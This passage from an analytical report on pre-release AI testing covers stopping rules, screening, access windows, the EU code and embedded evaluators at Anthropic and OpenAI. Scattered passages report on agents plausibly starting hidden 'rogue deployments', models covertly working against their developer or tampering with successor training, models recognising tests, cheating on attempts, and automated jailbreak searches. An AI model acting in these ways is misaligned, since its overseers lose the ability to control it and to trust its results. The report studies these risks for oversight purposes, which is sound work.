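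Shi and colleagues trained the program on more than 21,000 past attempts at three benchmarks and tested it on agents it had not seen. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of attempts with 95% accuracy and saved 26% of the steps. The average agent's score changed by 1.1 percentage points. On the other two benchmarks, it saved 13% to 25% of the steps with 89% to 97% accuracy.

These savings are modest for a method that needs a large archive of attempts at the same tasks. Errors also matter more in a search for rare abilities. If 5% of the stopped attempts have the wrong label, nearly 2% of all attempts do, so wrong labels would outnumber the successes of an agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts. The program also learns to recognize failure from older agents' attempts, so it would stop a new model too early if that model could recover from a situation in which its predecessors always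 gave up. An evaluator could reduce this risk by stopping only the attempts that look like successes, but would lose the savings on failures, which tend to cost more.

*E-valuator* (2025) describes a related method that lets the user choose an error rate in advance. After each step, the method tests whether the scores so far fit the pattern of attempts that end in a correct answer. A stated error rate makes the results easier to defend in a report, but the method still needs past attempts to learn the score patterns of correct and incorrect attempts.

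A simpler rule is to stop an attempt when the agent's own tests pass. *Done, But Still Working* (November 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, passed one of its own tests in 60% of its attempts in one scaffold. It then ran 18 more commands on average, which took up 27% of the cost of all attempts. In 80% to 87% of these cases, it submitted the solution it already had at the first pass. In another scaffold, 66% of the cost of attempts with a passing test came after the first pass. But three other models passed one of their own tests in at most 6% of attempts, so the rule would save almost nothing on them. Even for Qwen3.6, it would lose any improvements made after the first pass in the remaining 13% to 20% of cases.

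### Ending a test when the answer is clear

An evaluator can also decide after each attempt whether to run another. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies a classical method, the sequential probability ratio test, to agents. The evaluator chooses two success rates to tell apart and calculates how many times more likely the results are under one than under the other. Testing stops when this ratio passes an upper or lower limit. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer attempts on average.

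Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time or only 2%, with error rates of about 5%. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate by 0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225, and each success divides it by ten. The test ends when the ratio reaches 19 or falls to 1/19. Fifteen failures in a row are enough to conclude that the rate is 2%, and two successes in the first ten attempts are enough to conclude that it is 20%. A fixed-length test would need 30 attempts. An agent with a true rate of 2% would fail 15 times in a row in about 74% of tests. If it succeeds once, the test needs 26 failures in total to conclude that the rate is 2%.

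This method saves money but takes more calendar time, because the evaluator has to see one result before deciding on the next attempt. Running attempts in small batches is a compromise between the two, as the table shows for an agent that fails every time.

| Plan | Attempts | Time with 3-hour attempts | Time with 7-day attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 at once | 30 | 3 hours | 1 week |
| Batches of five | 15 | 9 hours | 3 weeks |
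| One at a time | 15 | 45 hours | 15 weeks |

Running short attempts in batches halves the cost and still finishes within a day. But when attempts last a week, an evaluator with a short access window has to run all 30 at once and pay full price.

The stopping rule has to be set before testing starts. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) warns that checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look convincing produces more false positives. With five equally spaced checks, each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. The paper uses statistician Stuart Pocock's correction, which applies a stricter level at every check, about 1.6% for five checks.

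The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) concludes that these methods save less when the models being compared are closer in performance. Two similar models may need almost the full suite. Similarly, an agent just below a danger threshold needs many more attempts than one far below it.

### Cheap tests first

Screening applies the same idea to whole test suites. Flash-HELM, which Hugging Face describes, runs cheap tests on every model and expensive ones only on the top candidates. A pre-release evaluator usually has only one new model, so it has to choose among kinds of test rather than among models. For example, staff could begin with short cyber tasks and set up a simulated network only if the agent does well on them.

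Screening works only if models that fail the cheap test would rarely pass the expensive one. Scores on the cheaper version of PaperBench, which leaves out running the code, correlated weakly with scores on the full version. An evaluator can check for such misses in advance by looking for older models that failed the cheap test but passed the expensive one. Screening also leaves the longest attempts until last, when the least of the access window remains. An evaluator who expects to need a week-long test is safer starting it on the first day and cancelling it if the cheap test's results make it unnecessary.

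### Brown's case for reporting curves

These methods produce curves, stage estimates and early stops, which do not fit in a table with one score per model. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, argued in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, that single scores hide trends in both ability and safety. He wants evaluators to plot performance against compute. He also wants developers to update their preparedness frameworks, the policies that link safeguards to measured abilities, to account for realistic use with a lot of compute.

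The second proposal is more important for pre-release tests. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model solves half of a set of tasks. A model that solves 40% with 5 million tokens and 60% with 50 million would need the safeguards only under the larger budget. If the framework doesn't specify a budget, whoever sets up the test can determine whether the safeguards are required by choosing one.

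Evaluators can plot performance against tokens, cost or time. Token totals depend on whether they include reread text, dollar costs soon go out of date because prices change, and times depend on the speed of the developer's servers. If evaluators published each attempt's duration and its numbers of fresh, cached and output tokens, readers could calculate any of the three.

*The Capability Frontier* extends the idea from one model to many. It plots the best performance that any combination of 21 models and repeated runs can reach at each cost. Compared with the best single model at the same cost, combining models cut the error rate by 54% on average over 16 benchmarks, and combining models with repeated runs cut it by 82%. The method corrects for luck, because the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. Users can combine a new model with others, so testing the model alone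 before release does not measure what they can achieve with it.

### METR's expenditure horizon

METR's time horizon uses only whether an agent passed or failed each task. Its newer measure, the expenditure horizon, gets more information from each attempt by using a continuous score and the whole performance curve. METR (2026) defines it as the amount of money at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better investment below that amount, and the human is the better investment above it.

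METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR concluded from interviews with two of them and estimates by a language model that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of graphics processors. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models appeared to make gains, but these came from chance variation in training times and vanished when METR reran their solutions. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

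A pass mark of 2% would have produced six failures, but the continuous score separated the models with a single attempt each. This kind of task therefore suits evaluators who can run only a few attempts. The agents' experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts, which METR considers inefficient. But giving agents 32 processors and letting them run experiments side by side roughly doubled how fast they used their token budget, compared with an earlier setup with eight processors. On tasks like this, more hardware can save evaluators some calendar time.

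The result depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. If a 1% improvement by a human costs $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The order of the two best models stayed roughly the same. The measure assumes that agents lose their advantage as spending grows, so it gives no figure for an agent that beats humans at every budget. A two-week access window has room for at most one repeat of a five-day attempt, and METR needed more than 40 reruns to check each promising solution.

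### Shared logs and confidential tests

Several of these methods rely on detailed results from earlier tests. The task filter needs each agent's outcome on each task, and programs that stop attempts early need full transcripts. Ndzomga notes that most benchmarks do not publish outcomes for each task, and asks their operators to release a file with one row per agent and task.

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, is building Every Eval Ever, a common format for such data. It comes with software that converts logs from widely used testing frameworks, including UK AISI's Inspect. Hugging Face's article argues that developers, academics and auditors now pay separately for overlapping tests, and that using each expensive result twice would save more than all compression methods combined. The savings claim seems too optimistic for agent suites, where the task filter alone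 saves half or more, but it is plausible for suites in which agents train models, since no general method makes those smaller.

Reusing other people's results can't replace testing an unreleased model, because nobody else has results for it. But existing results can supply the comparison with older models, and public logs can help an evaluator choose tasks, estimate the cost and set stopping rules before the access window opens. Reuse works only for public tasks. METR and UK AISI keep many of their tasks private to stop developers from training on them, so they have to build their own archives.

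Evaluators would find it harder to contribute their logs, because a transcript from a pre-release test can reveal a private task and its solution, the developer's unreleased model and its raw reasoning, or a working cyberattack. METR sends private tasks only to providers that keep no copies, and that policy would make little sense if METR then published the transcripts.

An evaluator could, however, provide much of the benefit without transcripts by publishing a table after launch that lists each task's code, approximate human completion time, scaffold, token budget, tokens used and outcome. Other evaluators could use it to draw capability curves, compare token use and judge how large a budget the next model needs. Publishing results per task still has some risk, since a developer could use a list of tasks that a model nearly solved to target training. To reduce that risk, evaluators might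 group tasks by length and subject.

Evaluators could share more under a confidentiality agreement. UK AISI and its American counterpart already test some models jointly, and AISI says it is sharing its work on token budgets with international partners. A developer could also give an outside evaluator the logs of its own tests on the same model, so that the evaluator could skip settings the developer has shown to work badly and use its time with the model for new questions. The evaluator would still have to repeat a sample of the developer's attempts, because the developer has an interest in the result.

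## Ways to give testers more time: rules, periodic reviews and standing access

Most methods for making testing cheaper don't lengthen the access window. Four other arrangements lengthen it or separate testing from the launch date. An EU code specifies a minimum testing time, and the US government has asked to see models before release. METR reviews whole companies on its own schedule, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises for weeks or months.

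### Twenty working days in the EU code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. An appendix to its safety and security chapter requires signatories to give evaluation teams time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

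Twenty business days is four weeks, longer than most outside tests took from 2024 to 2026. METR usually needs one to two weeks for a measurement, so it would have time to repeat one if a bug or a new checkpoint invalidated the first. A test like MirrorCode, with attempts of up to seven days, would also fit, with a week to spare if 45 agents ran in parallel. But the provision does not set how many of the 20 days must come after the final checkpoint arrives, so a developer could deliver that checkpoint on day 18 and still count all 20.

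The appendix also requires compute budgets that allow for sufficiently long runs, parallel execution and repeats, and engineering budgets that cover the search for software bugs and refusals that lower a score. It sets no amounts. The MirrorCode leaderboard's protocol would cost up to $271,000 if every attempt used its full week. An adequate budget under this rule would presumably also have to cover a second run.

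The chapter requires adequate staffing but does little to help outside evaluators get it, because a developer that hires one may rely on the evaluator's own assurance that it has enough people.

Two other provisions would have helped METR in earlier tests. Signatories must give evaluation teams information such as model specifications and past test results, where appropriate, which might have spared METR its trial and error with o1's tool formats. They also must not store or analyse an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission, so METR could have run its private tasks on the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with readable reasoning.

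### Whom the code binds

The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer that does not sign must still meet the duties in the AI Act, but can show compliance in another way. The European Commission says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

The chairs who led the drafting assumed that this meant about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* web page, which reproduces the text. The Act presumes that a model belongs to the group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models will pass that level within a few years. If all of them needed four weeks of outside testing, evaluators would run out of staff long before they ran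 out of compute.

Signatories can skip outside testing if they search early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and don't find one. They can also skip it if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. For this second exemption, the new model must score no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must have no reason to expect a new kind of risk.

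This second exemption saves staff time on small updates, but lightweight benchmarks can miss gains in an agent's capabilities. UK AISI found that newer models benefit more from large token budgets than older ones. Two models could therefore tie at 2.5 million tokens per attempt and differ widely at 50 million. A developer that tested only at the smaller budget could exempt a model that a full assessment would have flagged.

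Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they choose. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of training compute or a stage of development. Each signatory must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework. The lighter tests need not meet the standards in the appendix, so the 20 days do not apply to them.

### Up to 30 days for the US government

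In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The 30 days are a maximum, so the order does not guarantee testers any particular amount of time, whereas the EU's 20 business days are meant as a minimum.

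CAISI had one week with Claude Opus 4.6, so a full 30 days would be about four times as long. The order gives more time only to government testers, who would need enough staff to use it. METR and Apollo Research gain nothing from it unless the developer gives them access over the same period.

OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Lawfare reports. In a limited release, only some customers can use the model. Testers get a version that has stopped changing, and reports from real users add to the testers' findings.

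OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, describes automated attacks that continue throughout deployment to test the model's safeguards. By then, OpenAI had used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. That would keep about 970 Nvidia A100s busy for 30 days. When someone reports a jailbreak, staff reproduce it, fix it and test again. On 3 August, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to invent new attacks.

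These tests concern safeguards, which a developer can repair after release. Late results on an agent's abilities are harder to act on. If a test after launch shows that an agent can attack a well-defended network, the developer can restrict access, but some users may already have used the ability. With an open-weight model, nobody can take back downloaded copies.

### Reviews that do not wait for a launch

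A review that is not tied to a launch has no such deadline. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) planned regular assessments of the risk that a company loses control of its AI systems. Each would cover the whole company instead of one model. METR would draw on real-world effects, tests of the most advanced models, extrapolation and answers from the companies, and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

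The first of these, the Frontier Risk Report, came out in May 2026. METR says its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies use those models internally. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing.

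Testing a single model could not have supported that conclusion, because whether a rogue deployment succeeds depends partly on whether the company's monitoring software covers every agent and on how staff react to an alarm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) likewise argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model.

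The main advantage of periodic reviews for an evaluator short of calendar time is that nothing has to be ready by a launch date. Staff can wait for a 19-day attempt to finish, or repair a faulty task and run it again. One review can also cover several models, so the work does not grow with every release.

The drawback of periodic reviews is that results arrive late. METR has reviewed the sections on AI models automating AI research in two of Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2026) published its review of the February report on 8 May, in an original and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covers the August report and appeared on 5 November. In it, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible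 that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning.

That judgement became public 113 days after the date it refers to. If time horizons double about every 106 days, as METR's measurements of OpenAI's models implied, the best agents' horizon had doubled by the time the public could read that earlier agents might have crossed the line. Periodic reviews are better suited to questions whose answers change slowly, such as how well a company monitors its agents, than to the question of what the newest agent can do.

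### Automated tests that keep up with releases

Some developers' automated tests are fast enough to run for every new model. OpenAI's system card describes one called deployment simulation. OpenAI took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. Software then labelled the new replies for forbidden content. From these labels, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its rules on harassment.

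To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the result with that model's real use. The median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rare kinds of content. The test needs little staff time, and OpenAI can repeat it for each new model.

It works because each test consists of a single reply. An agent's attempt might have 200 turns, and the first command that differs from the recorded one changes everything after it. The evaluator then has to run the agent to the end in a working sandbox, which brings back the cost and the waiting time. For long agent tasks, the realistic way to test frequently is to run a small, fixed set of attempts and check for a change since the last checkpoint.

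### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR staff had begun to work inside the company with employee-like access. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks.

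METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

The first assessment measured how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which no access window could have shown. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on site. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

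METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. One benchmark index showed a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

Unlike in an ordinary agent test, the main cost of this work was staff time. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 1,100 hours, which comes to $132,000 at $120 an hour, the cost of METR's human engineers. That is about ten times the most that the tokens in METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max test would have cost. METR took no payment from Anthropic. It received free tokens but used them mainly to analyse data, because it could study results that Anthropic had already produced.

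Reviewing four companies twice a year at this depth would take about 220 person-weeks, or nearly five people working full-time. The cost would be modest, but few people have the right skills, and METR already says it cannot cover every notable model.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

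For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's post, a broader right to redact than the narrow categories it announced in October. METR also notes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of data they cannot see, even though the experts who can see it are uncertain about the answer.

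Some of this secrecy may be unavoidable. If AI is accelerating a company's research, the best evidence probably includes the methods that rivals would most like to copy. An evaluator with a week of access to a model has less to hide and can publish nearly everything, but could not have determined whether AI was accelerating the company's research.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them.

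Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing or internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its shorter pilot. The table compares both pilots with METR's work at Anthropic.

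| Arrangement | Time | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks for the first assessment | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, and Apollo needs confirmation before it uses what employees say |
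| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

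Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this stage of training, a model learns from scored attempts. METR sets its own priorities within the run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and the records of OpenAI's monitoring software. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

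These arrangements fall short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than that, and Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners and welcomes the pilots, but argues that they do not meet Altman's commitment.

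This is still much more time than earlier evaluations allowed. Apollo had less than 12 days with Claude Opus 4.6, too little to develop new experiments for a model that recognised the old ones. Six people working full-time for four months would have about 100 person-weeks. Evaluators on site also arrange accounts, tools and permissions only once, and can ask a researcher about a faulty interface instead of diagnosing it from outside.

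But the pilots concern alignment and safeguards, and focus on training and internal use. None measures how long a task the next model can complete or tests whether it can break into a network. Those tests still have to fit between the arrival of a near-final checkpoint and the launch, unless OpenAI lets its on-site partners run them too.

### What a delay would cost

Any rule that delays a release also delays the benefits to people who would use the model. OpenAI makes this argument about cyber defence. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks, so early access lets defenders repair their systems first. OpenAI warns that this opportunity may narrow as models become better at attacking.

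A developer can give defenders early access without releasing the model to everyone, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders. Such early access answers much of the objection for cybersecurity but less of it for ordinary users, who would still have to wait.

The argument also relies on test results, because someone has to measure whether a model favours defenders. That balance can change quickly. OpenAI's next generation of models solved UK AISI's hardest simulated network, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved. A developer that shortened the test of a new model because its predecessor favoured defenders would skip the measurement just when the balance might have changed.

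Competition is the harder problem. If one developer waits four weeks and its rivals do not, customers may switch. With a doubling time of 106 days, the frontier time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(28/106), or about 1.2, in 28 days. By this rough estimate, the waiting developer would sell a model whose time horizon was about a sixth shorter than the frontier's. This lag should not accumulate, because the developer can train its next model while evaluators test the current one.

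A developer can also shorten the wait by letting testers start on an earlier checkpoint. If outside testers began three weeks before training ended, most of the setup, elicitation and task repair would add no delay, and only the main run and the review would have to wait for the final checkpoint. But the final version may behave differently, as o1 did, so testers would have to repeat at least part of the work.

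A common rule would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of longer testing, but no current rule covers every serious competitor. The EU code applies only to those who sign it, and the American framework is voluntary. Standing access avoids the problem because evaluators on site can work for months without delaying a launch. This gives competitors no advantage as long as the launch doesn't wait for the results, but then a model may already be on sale when the findings appear.

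### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic says evaluators need independence, and it does not want them to hold equity in the company they assess. Yet it pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced this arrangement, it said pooled or government funding would be better.

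Refusing payment only partly protects an evaluator's independence. METR and Transluce take no money from the developers they work with, but both receive free tokens or compute, and both need the developers' permission for access. OpenAI reviews and approves the Transluce staff who take part. A developer may not renew an evaluator's access after a harsh report, and the evaluator may soften its wording for that reason without being asked.

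Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot send them away, whereas evaluators are at Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies agreed to it. Pooled funding could pay the evaluators' salaries, but it could not guarantee access to an unreleased model, because no developer has to sell that access. Access without the developer's consent would require a legal duty to provide it.

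Goodfire's position is different because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

Publication rights are the main safeguard at present. If an evaluator can disclose what it requested, what the company refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions, hiding a bad result becomes riskier for the developer. Readers can also judge how much to trust a finding even if they cannot see the evidence. Publication does not ensure that the developer acts on the finding, however. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

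Deeper access also creates a security risk, because each additional person who can reach a model's internal files is another possible route for theft. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit how many people get this access and to screen them, but they can also use the screening to keep out people they find inconvenient.

### Harm before the release

Apollo Research disputes an assumption behind all of this, that a model becomes dangerous at release. It argues that some of the most serious risks of losing control arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before the public can use it. For example, an agent might start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo also argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught incidents such as the 2026 one involving Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development.

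A longer access window does not help with this, and could make matters slightly worse if the developer keeps using the model for its own work while outsiders test it for four weeks. The EU code covers the earlier period with lighter tests at trigger points, but developers run those tests themselves. Standing access goes further because METR can examine checkpoints from an OpenAI training run and Apollo can study how models behave in internal use. But if Transluce finds a problem in a model that OpenAI never releases, the finding will go to the board's committee and will not be published.

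Testing during training also multiplies the expense and the reading time. Repeating METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 20 checkpoints, for example, would cost up to $246,000 in tokens. Reading the attempts that software flags for cheating would take another 540 hours, more than three months of work for one person. Software can do much of this reading if attempts at successive checkpoints are similar, but it is most likely to fail when a model has just learned a new way to cheat. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a sample of checkpoints from a single training run.
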